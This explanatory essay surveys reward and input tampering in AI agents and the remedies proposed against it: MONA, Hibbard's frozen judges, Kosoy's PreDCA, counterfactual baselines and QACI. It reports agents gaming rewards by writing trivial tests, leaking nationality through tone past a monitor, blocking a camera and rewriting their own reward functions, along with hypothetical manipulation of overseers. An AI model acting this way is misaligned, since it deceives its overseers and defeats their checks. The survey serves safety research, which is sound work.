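It isn't always clear which descriptions count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the observations and the relevant facts beyond an intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but that is within the intended range. No description of a house sale can mention everything, so the designers have to decide how selective it may be. Everything in the question about Alice's leaking roof was true,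 and a loose enough rule would permit it.

One possible remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, including how it came to have its present view. If a fixed course of action reliably completes the task, a reward function can be written that gives reward only while the agent follows it. In the second gridworld, the function would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the actions directly. The remedy also doesn't protect against function tampering, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward once a new one has replaced it.

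Everitt and colleagues' more practical answer is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. They take this idea from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, whose 2012 paper also proposed judging the future by people's present values. An agent that plans ahead maintains a belief state, a summary of its past actions and observations that helps it predict later ones. Suppose the agent has covered its view with four fake diamonds, and all the fakes will disappear if it tries to add a fifth. To predict what it would see then, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamond is. A reward function based on the belief state can therefore count real diamonds even while the agent's view is full of fakes.

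In Alice's case, the modelled Alice would judge the agent's own expectations about the sale. If the agent expected her to lose her garden and see less of her neighbours, omitting this from the question would no longer help, because her judgement wouldn't depend on how the question was worded.

This works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the agent from one encoding to the other, an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite of what it had before. A TI-considering agent would foresee this and might resist improvements to its own predictive model, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would not.

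Even with a stable predictive model, the agent may find beliefs that the reward function scores wrongly, and seek out situations that produce them. Everitt and colleagues reply that if the agent leaves its predictive model alone, its beliefs keep a steady relation to the world, so they are interpretable at least in principle. A modelled human adds a step, because a neural network's belief state is a long list of numbers, which Alice can't judge until something translates it into words or pictures. That translation is another input that could be false, and making sure it is true is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

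A belief state may also leave out things that matter. An agent that has learned only to predict its observations has no reason to represent facts that no possible observation would reveal. If Alice would regret the sale for the rest of her life but never show it, her regret might not appear in the agent's beliefs.

### MONA: approving one step at a time

All these designs keep an agent that plans far ahead and change what it plans for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten its planning instead. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent in state s chooses an action a to maximise

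r(s, a) + expected later rewards

A MONA agent leaves out the later rewards and maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. As with the approval agents in REALab, the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns long-term strategies only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

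A MONA agent doesn't count later rewards when it chooses an action, so in a causal influence diagram there is no longer a directed path from that action to a later reward in its objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. A MONA agent would therefore have no reason to make Alice more receptive tonight so that she approves of selling tomorrow, but it could still gain by describing tonight's proposal misleadingly.

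Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The agent therefore helped set the standard for its own work, much as an agent does when it chooses a consultation.

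After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward on average but did better on held-out tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

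In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

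Ordinary agents scored above 0.4. They had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, but the penalties from a monitor that looked for references to nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while those of the MONA agents, which had roughly reached the limit of 0.4, hardly changed. The monitor doesn't seem to have taught the agents to hide this, because in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality and the ordinary agent still conveyed it only through tone.

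The third setting was a gridworld in which the agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so the intended outcome was a single box in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training stopped it from doing so.

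How the overseer arrives at the approval matters a great deal, especially for a modelled human. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the language model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as the summary's approval. This prevented function tampering, because the agent in training couldn't alter the frozen model, but the agent could still influence the model's input. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

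Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. They expect a similar failure if a human overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, because the agent could gain by nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing the cheat. A modelled human who lived through a simulated future before judging it would be vulnerable in the same way.

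MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA agents also can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, since they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating. They intend it for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

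### Evidence from current models

Few experiments so far have tested whether language models tamper with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and finds weak positive evidence in both. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models gaming their tasks, which need not involve tampering. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of test cases, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review leaves open whether models would do this without such special training. Outside these experiments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026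 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

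## Judging the future by people as they are now: Hibbard and Kosoy

An agent that scores simulated futures by its present reward function gains nothing by editing that function. If the function consists of modelled people, the agent has to ask people as they are today about a world they haven't lived in. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes how an agent could do this for everyone alive. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed that the AI infer what people wanted before it existed, instead of asking them.

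### Two agents and a model of everyone

In 2001 Hibbard suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them show more happiness, whether or not their lives improved.

His later design divides the work between two agents. The first, π_model, only observes. It needs to see how people respond to an AI, so many surrogate agents talk to people on its behalf, one agent to each person. The surrogates don't communicate with each other, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. From the resulting record, π_model learns a model of the world and the people in it. Hibbard proves that it will report this model accurately. It looks for the most probable model of past events, so a false report would not help it, and it doesn't predict what anyone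 will do with the report.

The second agent, π_act, acts in the world and uses the model to decide what is good. It asks a modelled version of each person to rate a possible future from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. The model is probabilistic, so a modelled person may answer differently on different runs. The agent weights each answer by its probability, so it can't keep only the most favourable one. If the modelled Alice says 0.2 in three quarters of runs and 0.6 in the rest, her rating is 0.3.

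Hibbard prefers this to having people write down their values, because the modelled people can rate a vast number of futures that nobody would think to mention. He admits the design is very intrusive, since it requires watching everyone closely for a long time. He suggests people might consent to being watched in exchange for having their values count.

### The date of the judges

In the simplest version of the design, the agent asks the future Alice how her life has been going. She is part of the world that the agent can change, so it can raise her rating by changing her. To prevent this, Hibbard gives the utility function three arguments:

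u(h_m, h_x, h′)

- h_m is the history from which the agent learns its model.
- h_x is the history at the end of which it takes people's values.
- h′ is the possible future that those people judge.

The simplest version sets h_x to h′, so the people in each future judge it themselves. Hibbard's agent instead uses u(h_m, h_m, h′), so the judges are people as they were when the agent learned its model.

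Suppose the agent can drug everyone into contentment or cure a common disease. With invented ratings out of 10, the date of the judges decides which plan wins:

| Plan | Rating by the people it produces | Rating by people now |
|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone into contentment | 10 | 2 |
| Cure a common disease | 7 | 8 |

The agent chooses the drug over curing the disease only if it asks the people who have taken the drug. If it asks people as they are now, it cures the disease, and it has no reason to make future people easier to please because their ratings don't count.

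The present Alice can't report on a life she hasn't lived, so the agent has to show it to her. It runs the model at two dates, today and the end of the possible future, and connects them. The modelled Alice of today explores the future world by sight and sound, then rates it. Because she chooses where to look, the agent has less scope to mislead her than it would with a slanted question about a leaking roof. But π_act supplies the software that produces the pictures, and she sees only a short period. If the drug has no visible effects, she may find a cheerful household and rate the future 9 instead of 2. Hibbard accepts that looking at a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects that people on the whole would give catastrophes low ratings, which is more plausible for a famine than for a drug that makes everyone smile.

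### What freezing costs

Any mistake in the frozen model persists. Suppose the model predicts that people would rate constant surveillance at 8, when they would give it 3. The agent builds a world full of cameras, and complaints from the people living there don't lower its score. An agent that searches hard for high ratings will tend to find such mistakes. Designers can make the first model more accurate by giving π_model a longer history and more computing power, but they can't make it perfect.

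Freezing also shuts out moral learning. Suppose people in 1800 would have rated a future with equal rights for women at 3, while the people living in that future rate it at 9. The drug's ratings are similar, at 2 beforehand and 10 afterwards. Freezing uses only the earlier ratings, so it rejects both futures. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and thinks our descendants would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems served our old values.

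The loss is partial, because people can approve of a future in which their descendants have changed their minds. Someone who values open debate might rate highly a future in which people have debated freely and reached conclusions she now finds odd. But this applies only to changes she would accept in advance, given what she can see of them.

Hibbard therefore wants the agent to periodically learn a new model and determine people's values again, perhaps at every time step. He thinks a utility function that falls badly behind people's values is a bigger risk than one that changes.

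Whether refreshing brings back the incentive to change people depends on how the agent adds up its scores. Suppose it could run a campaign to make people content with less. People now would rate each of the next two years at 5 with the campaign and 6 without it, but after a year of the campaign they would rate the second year at 9. An agent that scored each year by the ratings people would give in that year would get 5 + 9 = 14 with the campaign and 12 without it, so it would run the campaign. Hibbard's agent scores both years by the ratings of people now, so the campaign gets only 10 and the agent leaves people alone.

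But if the agent foresees the refresh, it may have a reason to stop people from changing, like the TI-considering agent that avoided the user in the gridworld. Suppose that people left alone will want a different kind of world next year, and that the refreshed agent will give it to them. People now would rate that world at 4, so keeping everyone's opinions as they are is worth up to 2 points by the present ratings. A TI-ignoring agent would have neither incentive.

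Even an agent with no wish to influence the next set of judges can change them gradually. If each year's judges would tolerate 1% less privacy than they have, then after 50 years people could have about 60% of the privacy they started with, without any year's judges having objected. The proof about π_model doesn't protect against this, because only the first history came from surrogates, and later ones include the agent's own actions. Even a perfectly accurate new model may therefore describe people whom the agent has already changed.

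Hibbard offers a partial answer. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent won't choose to replace its own utility function, so he makes the refresh part of the agent's definition, and it happens regardless of the agent's present utility function. This prevents the agent from refusing the refresh, but not from influencing people beforehand. He also recognises that an agent's present utility function can conflict with a definition that will replace it, and notes that Armstrong calls one such conflict "motivated value selection". Hibbard argues that agents which model themselves could avoid the conflict.

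Refreshing also raises the question of whose ratings count. Hibbard fixes the list of people between refreshes so that the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone who would be dead when the agent takes people's values counts as 0. Suppose two people rate the world at 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the dead were dropped from the average, the agent could raise it to 0.9 by killing the unhappy person. With the dead counted as 0, killing that person lowers the average to 0.45. To bring in later generations, Hibbard suggests that the people already on the list decide by consensus who else counts as human, but an agent could try to influence that consensus too.

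### PreDCA: finding the people who came before the AI

In Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the AI looks for the people who existed before it and works out what they were trying to achieve, without consulting anyone in the ordinary sense.

It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical framework in which an AI describes the universe from the outside, with itself as one program among many. The framework includes a test for which programs the universe is running. If a robot would move left when a certain program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the universe is running that program. A person also counts as a program, namely whatever computation their brain carries out. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI then goes through these steps:

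1. It finds its precursors, which are agents that could have acted in a way that prevented the AI from existing. Alice is one if she could have left the computer switched off.
2. It classifies them. If a precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation built by someone hostile. Otherwise, it decides which precursors are human.
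3. It infers a utility function for each human precursor from that person's policy, meaning what they would do in each situation.
4. It combines these utility functions and chooses the actions that best satisfy the result.

An AI's precursors are those who could have prevented it from existing. Kosoy later suggested identifying the user as the precursor with the closest two-way connection to the AI, meaning the one who sees almost everything it outputs and whose own actions soon reach its sensors.

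To infer a utility function U, the AI looks for a goal that the person pursues well and that is simple to describe. Roughly, it gives each candidate the score

−log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well on U) − (bits needed to describe U)

Suppose Alice goes to a market stall with 16 kinds of produce, four of them red, and picks an apple, a strawberry, a tomato and a red pepper. With invented description lengths, three possible goals compare as follows:

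| Alice's supposed goal | Chance that random picks do as well | Bits for success | Bits to describe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 1 in 256 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Exactly these four items in this order | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Anything that isn't red | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The goal of picking exactly those four items fits her behaviour best, but it takes as much information to describe as the behaviour itself, so it explains nothing. The AI concludes instead that she likes red things.

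### What the timing closes off

The AI can't change what Alice was like before it existed. If it drugs her, rewires her brain or talks her into selling her house, the earlier Alice still had the same policy, and the AI still has to serve her utility function. Creating a million people who love whatever it does wouldn't help either, because their existence would depend on the AI's behaviour and so they would not be precursors. The AI also can't slant a question, because it doesn't ask one.

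This is an uninfluenceable learning process, in the sense used in the example of the child choosing which parent to ask. The AI can keep improving its estimate of Alice's values for as long as it runs, whereas Hibbard's agent can correct its model of people's values only by using the values they hold at a later date.

The cut-off excludes only the new AI's influence. If older AI systems have spent years shaping Alice's opinions, those opinions are part of the person the new AI finds.

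The AI also can't tell from the timing how to interpret Alice's gullibility. Her policy includes how she would respond to manipulation, so the earlier Alice may already have been disposed to sell after hearing about the leaking roof. This could mean that she wants to sell whenever somebody mentions the roof, or that she wants to keep the house and is easily misled. The AI has to choose between these explanations by how simple each goal is and how well she pursues it, much as the agent in the heroin example had to interpret what Alice would do once drugged.

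### Objections and replies

One reader objected that the AI can't observe the past directly and has to reconstruct it from traces, such as photographs or the contents of someone's house, which somebody could destroy or forge. A defender of PreDCA replied that events leave so many traces that a sufficiently capable AI could work out what had happened. The reader asked whether anyone could bound how much evidence would survive, and the defender conceded that the question deserved more thought. The AI has little reason to forge evidence, because it would know that the evidence was false. The danger comes mainly from other people, or from an AI too weak to detect their deception.

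A stranger objection is that an AI that prefers simple explanations may conclude that it lives in a simulation, if a simulator's world is simpler to describe than ours. It would then treat the simulator as its precursor and serve the simulator's goals instead of Alice's, even though nobody had changed Alice.

Discarding hypotheses with hostile precursors requires a reliable way to recognise them, and Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for building one. She later thought it might be unnecessary, because she conjectured that an AI and a user who share a universe and can observe each other closely will reach compatible beliefs. The AI would then believe it was in a simulation only if the user should believe so too, and would still identify the right person as its user. But she noted that the argument is circular if the conjecture also requires the two to have similar goals.

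A critic suggested that a simulator could adjust tiny details of the simulation so that it is more closely connected to the AI than Alice is. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI sees, including Alice's responses to it, so Alice would still qualify as a user. The AI would then find two users and discard the hypothesis. Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that represents Alice too crudely for her to count as an agent, and did not resolve that case.

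Other objections concern the utility function. Kosoy's score rules out the possibility that Alice wants the opposite of what she picks, as the third row of the market example shows, but only by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann said any such method needs a normative assumption of this kind. The assumption seems reasonable for buying fruit, but less so for decisions that people regularly get wrong in the same direction, where a simple bias could be mistaken for a simple goal.

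Kosoy conjectured in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that two utility functions that share an ideal policy are essentially equivalent. Readers found counterexamples, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, though she thought a revised version might hold. In one counterexample, the two functions differ only in the value they assign to what would follow an action the agent never takes. So, as in the heroin model, Alice's policy may not show how she would value situations she would never bring about herself, and a powerful AI could bring about many of them.

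*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly that utility functions are the wrong way to represent human values. It argues that people may hold values they can't weigh on a common scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Kosoy thinks it is confused to claim that people don't have utility functions. In her view, calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" makes sense only if we suppose that people have more or less well-defined values. That is a good reason to suppose that people have values, but it doesn't show that a single number can represent them.

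Kosoy's own framework restricts which values it can represent. Its "monotonicity principle" prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not run. If Alice wants no one to simulate a suffering person, the AI can't represent that wish in the obvious way. Kosoy calls the constraint bizarre and has only speculative explanations for it. She has also called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

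PreDCA also raises the problem of moral learning, since it fixes people's values at a certain date and never updates them. Kosoy doesn't consider this a real problem, because if Alice wants future generations to settle moral questions for themselves, her utility function includes that wish and the AI will respect it. One critic granted this but thought the method would still permanently affect the future, because the inferred function might also preserve biases and local customs that people would later have abandoned.

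### From PreDCA to superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). In this version, an "imitator" receives the policy of an "original" and pursues the same goals much more effectively. She points out that the imitator can infer the original's goals exactly only if the original already pursues them perfectly, in which case the original needs no help. If the original is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals could cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better.

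The imitator therefore needs some other advantage. Kosoy considers giving it extra senses and actions, but this could go wrong if the imitator valued having a person's experiences for itself. For example, it might give itself the apparent experience of Alice enjoying her garden, which would do nothing for Alice. Kosoy prefers to give the imitator faster or more powerful computing hardware, so that it can think better than the original about the same goals.

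Kosoy described PSI as still informal. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, wrote in a review of the agenda that it gives the AI an "unhackable pointer to human values", though he thought it mattered mainly as a proof of concept. "Unhackable" fairly describes the timing, if the AI has correctly identified the person, but nobody has proved that the AI would identify the right person or infer the right values.

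Kosoy has since discussed a related proposal, computational superimitation (COSI). She hopes that a superintelligent AI will eventually be based on COSI or something developed from it. She says this should wait until researchers have developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions on small models, and until further delay is infeasible because other projects are about to build an unaligned superintelligence.

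### Freezing answers or freezing aims

Hibbard holds people's current responses fixed, while Kosoy holds fixed the goals that explain how they act. The difference matters when a person is wrong about what would be good for her. Suppose Alice believes she would be miserable if she left her house, but every time she has moved before, she has been happier within a year. Hibbard's agent shows the modelled Alice her life after a sale. If seeing it doesn't overcome her dread of moving, she rates that life low, at 0.3, and the agent keeps the house. Kosoy's AI might conclude that Alice wants a pleasant home and good company, that her dread is a mistake, and that selling would serve her better.

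That could be an improvement, but the AI could also mistake a real attachment for an error. With Hibbard's design, someone could at least show the real Alice the same pictures and compare her answer with the modelled Alice's rating. An inferred utility function is harder to check, because it may be right even when it differs from what she says. If she protests about the sale, Kosoy's AI can treat the protest as further evidence of what she wanted before the AI existed. But once the AI is confident it has understood its precursors, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires, which Kosoy lists as a weakness of PreDCA.

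## Asking what the human would have said: counterfactual baselines and their choice

Hibbard and Kosoy protect Alice's values by taking them from a time before the agent could affect them. But a designer may want the answer she would give after months of thinking about her house, without the effects of anything the agent did to her in that time. The agent then has to work out what she would have said if it had behaved differently. That alternative behaviour is the baseline policy, and the reward function Alice would have given under it is the counterfactual reward function. Armstrong and colleagues used a counterfactual reward function in their grid experiment, where they scored agents by what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

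### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain the method with a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and judging by their looks gives the right answer two thirds of the time. At the door, the robot can give someone an adult's wristband, refuse them one, or ask for identification, for which it loses 1 point. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the person afterwards, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

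The designers meant the wristbands to show who is an adult. But the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband at the door and selling them all drinks later.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to make the reward at the bar depend on whether the customer *would have had* a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. Let X be the event that the customer has a wristband, π₀ the baseline policy, *s* a possible starting state of the world (the customer is an adult or isn't) and *h* everything the robot has done and seen. The probability of the counterfactual event Y is then

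P(Y | h) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀)

The robot's own choices affect only P(s | h), its belief about how things stood before it acted. Giving a wristband to a fifteen-year-old doesn't make him any more likely to have been an adult, so the robot no longer gains by it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable for any fixed baseline. Under their rules, two ways of running the door and the bar compare as follows:

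| What the robot does | Average score if real wristbands count | Average score if counterfactual wristbands count |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a wristband, then serves everyone who still has one | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gives wristbands only to people who look adult, then serves everyone who has one | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A policy can be a useful baseline even if it would be a bad way to behave. A robot that asked for identification at every opportunity would average −1 under the original scoring, but its wristbands would be accurate. That makes its policy a useful baseline, and the real robot never has to follow it.

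### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues draw this method as a causal influence diagram containing two copies of almost everything. In the actual world, the agent chooses its own actions. In the other, which the agent only predicts, a fixed baseline policy acts instead. Each reward takes the state of the world from the actual copy and the reward function from the imagined one. For Alice's house, the two routes to a reward are:

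agent's action → what actually happens to the house → reward

baseline policy → what the imagined Alice says → reward

No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the imagined Alice. The actual Alice is also in the diagram, and the agent can still talk to her or drug her, but what she says can affect a reward only by changing what the agent does next.

The agent therefore loses its incentive to make the actual Alice easier to satisfy or to avoid her when she is about to correct it. It still has an incentive to make her answers more informative about what the imagined Alice would have said. This result requires the same three assumptions as current-RF optimisation, including that the reward function is private. As with direct learning, this remaining incentive gives the agent some reason not to distort Alice's opinions, but may also give it reason to interrogate her.

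In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, one suggested baseline is to go to the user's tile and stay there. An agent that has learned how users make corrections can predict that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond without needing to visit the user first.

The method has an advantage over direct learning, in which the designers must specify how Alice's behaviour relates to values that nobody can observe. Here the agent predicts behaviour, namely what she would say under a baseline, and it can learn to do this from experience. The method works only if she responds to events in the same way in the actual and baseline worlds, and it can require a lot of computation.

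The agent might still gain by editing the software that makes the prediction. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose that it plan using its current learning process, much as a current-RF agent plans using its current reward function.

### A convenient baseline

The proof that Y is unriggable takes the baseline as given, so it does not rule out rigging by an agent that can influence which baseline is used.

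Suppose that under baseline A, the agent doesn't mention the house for a month and then asks Alice a plain question. She would tell it to keep the house. Under baseline B, it answers her questions about money every evening, and she would end up telling it to sell. Either could pass for an agent that isn't trying to influence her. The two resulting reward functions score the agent's plans like this:

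| Plan | Score by what Alice would say under A | Score by what Alice would say under B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the house and keep it | 5 | 1 |
| Sell the house | 2 | 9 |

If the designers have fixed baseline A, the agent repairs the house and scores 5. It may calculate that it could have scored 9 under B, but it can't do anything with that fact. Selling still scores 2, and no action turns one baseline into the other. An agent that can choose the baseline faces a different problem:

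choose a and π₀ to maximise the score of a under the reward function that π₀ would have produced

The agent picks B, sells the house and scores 9. This is the same problem as when the agent chooses the consultation, except that here it chooses the imagined history.

The agent can influence which baseline is used even without an explicit menu to choose from. If its instructions are to act on what Alice would have said "without undue influence", it can gain by interpreting "undue" in the way that leads to baseline B. If the baseline is instead the agent's usual behaviour, an agent that anticipates this can make evening talks about money its usual practice. To rule that out, the designers have to write the baseline as a definite policy that doesn't refer to the agent's own habits.

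Even with a fixed baseline, the easier reward function can win if the agent predicts badly. Say the designers have fixed A, but the agent is only 60% sure that Alice would have said to keep the house, and gives the remaining 40% to the reward function that favours selling. Its expected scores are

keep: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

sell: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8

So the agent sells the house, even though it thinks she would more likely have said to keep it, and it would still prefer to sell until it was about 73% sure of that answer. The agent hasn't manipulated anyone. It prefers selling because the reward function that favours selling happens to use bigger numbers. The commenter raised the same difficulty about comparing scales against the heroin model.

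The example also shows the size of the remaining incentive. If the agent could find out for certain what Alice would have said, it would expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 points. It would therefore give up as many as 1.8 points to learn the answer.

### When the baseline is a poor guide

The obvious baseline, in which the agent does nothing, can produce a very odd imagined world. If Alice's new household assistant had stood silently in the hall for a year, she would probably have decided it was broken and sent it back, so there is no sensible answer to what she would have told it about her house. A baseline in which nobody built the agent is worse, because she would have had no agent to instruct.

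Other baselines are reasonable, but it is hard to predict how people would respond under them. The agent seldom or never follows the baseline itself, so it has little direct evidence of those responses. The imagined world also diverges from the actual one over time. After a week, the imagined Alice is nearly the same as the actual one, but after ten years she may have a different job and be married to someone the actual Alice has never met. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, so its errors carry over into the reward function.

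A more serious problem is that the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose it starts repairing the house, lifts the floorboards and finds rotten joists. Alice sees them and tells it to stop and sell. Under baseline A, nobody would have lifted the floorboards, so the imagined Alice still wants to keep the house and the agent carries on with the repairs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may disregard an update the user would not have made under the baseline.

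This drawback is hard to remove without also removing the protection against manipulation. Alice might change her answer because the agent showed her rotten joists or because it wore her down with sales talk. A counterfactual reward function excludes both changes because it excludes everything that results from the agent's departure from the baseline. A designer could choose a baseline under which the agent inspects the house and reports what it finds, but would then have to anticipate which discoveries will matter.

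For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method doesn't help people who want actual control over the agent in the actual world. They propose the causal counterfactual instead, which ties the reward to real events that the agent can neither influence nor rule out. At the venue, drinks would count towards the reward only if a human had checked the customer's age. Unless it has been fined, the robot doesn't know whether a customer was checked, so it treats each customer as if the check had taken place and serves those it believes to be adults. If the actual event becomes certain whatever the agent does, the agent follows the reward function that goes with it. For Alice, an independent person could ask a few randomly chosen clients what they wanted, in a way the agent couldn't affect. This is easier to arrange for ages than for values, since a document can establish someone's age.

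### QACI: changing one file in the past

A designer can also imagine a change to the information the person received, instead of a change to the agent's behaviour. Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), does this with a person who lived before the AI did. Leake works at Orthogonal, a research organisation that calls QACI its best candidate for a formal goal to give an AI. The fullest explanation is by Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, where characters from a Japanese cartoon work out the mathematics at a whiteboard. With Alice as the person, it goes as follows:

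1. Before anyone launches the AI, Alice generates a very large file of random data, perhaps several gigabytes, and looks at it straight away. If it contained a question, she would spend about a week on it and save an answer in another file. In reality it contains noise, so she does nothing more.
2. A mathematical definition specifies a search through possible universes for one that contains this file. So much random data is very unlikely to occur twice, so the file works as an address for Alice's computer. Other records, such as a copy of Wikipedia, help to pick out our world.
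3. The definition replaces the random file with another of the same length, which contains a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
4. It follows the altered world forward until Alice's answer appears.
5. Alice can answer with a formula that scores actions, or with a question for another run of the same week. She can pass notes to herself through many runs before she settles on a formula.
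6. The AI chooses the action that it estimates would score highest.

As with Christiano's hypothetical human, nobody carries out the calculation, and the AI has to guess the result as well as it can. Leake's AI also acts only once, and she expects it would use that action to build and launch a better AI.

Alice is out of the AI's causal reach because her week was over before the launch. In the dialogue, the definition identifies the AI by a file of its own and requires this file to come causally after her answer. Leake and Persson leave out that condition in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. To place the question at the right point in history, they rely on two large records of the world, one from before the random file existed and one from after it existed but before the launch. They consider tying the definition more closely to the AI's own code or action but doubt that this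 would help much with the problems that worry them.

The AI doesn't choose the wording of the questions. One of Leake's characters objects that an AI allowed to ask questions would ask whichever one "brainhacks" the user into the easiest answer. The proposed solution is to fix the text of the opening question, and Alice writes every later question herself. Leake took the idea of consulting a past user from PreDCA. PreDCA searches for an agent and infers its aims, whereas QACI searches for a piece of data and reads the person's reply.

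### Whether the search finds Alice

The AI can't change what Alice did before the launch, but it may be able to make the definition pick out something else as her answer. Any later AI, including this one, would have a reason to fill the world's computers with forged answers so that the search finds those instead, and it could do this without persuading Alice of anything.

Leake and Persson give the real answer two advantages. A signature, such as a long cryptographic hash, makes an accidental match unlikely. The search also favours the match that comes soonest after the question, so a human who replies within a week should beat an AI that forges an answer later. Leake distinguishes such forgeries from innocent errors, where the search lands on unrelated data and returns nonsense. Forgeries all push the result the same way, but she hopes innocent errors will mostly cancel out, because the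 definition combines scores from many possible locations, weighted by how simple each is to describe.

Suppose the combination is a plain average, the simplest version Leake and Persson consider. In Alice's true answer, keeping her house scores 0.6 and selling it scores 0.3. In the forged answers, keeping it scores 0 and selling it scores 1. Selling then wins once the forgeries have more than about 23% of the total weight. Leake and Persson mention a bargaining rule designed to resist threats as a possible replacement for the average. Leake also leaves open whether an alien superintelligence could forge any file at all, perhaps by generating every possible file across the branches of a quantum multiverse, and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

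### What else the altered world contains

If the search does find Alice, the definition still has to follow everything else in her world for a week, and an accident might stop her from answering, such as a lorry hitting her. Leake's safeguard lets Alice set up a large network of runs, so that if one fails to produce a coherent answer, later ones can work from the others. This protects against accidents that affect a single run, but it helps less against anything that would happen in every run, since they all start from the same point in history.

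Alice may also realise that she is hypothetical. She knows the plan, so when she finds a message where she expected random data, she can infer that her world exists only inside a definition. In the dialogue, one character panics at this idea, and another replies that people who understand their position would cooperate with whoever is consulting them. The designers would have to pick someone who would cooperate, and be right about her. Even then, she would know that she was writing an AI's goal, so the non-causal pressure that threatened Christiano's 2012 construction would return.

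The most troubling of Leake's unsolved problems is that someone in the altered world might launch an unaligned superintelligence during the interval. It could seize Alice's computer and write the answer itself. Because this would happen soon after the question, a preference for early answers might not exclude the AI's answer. The danger could grow with each run, since Alice's notes may contain discoveries that make such an AI easier to build.

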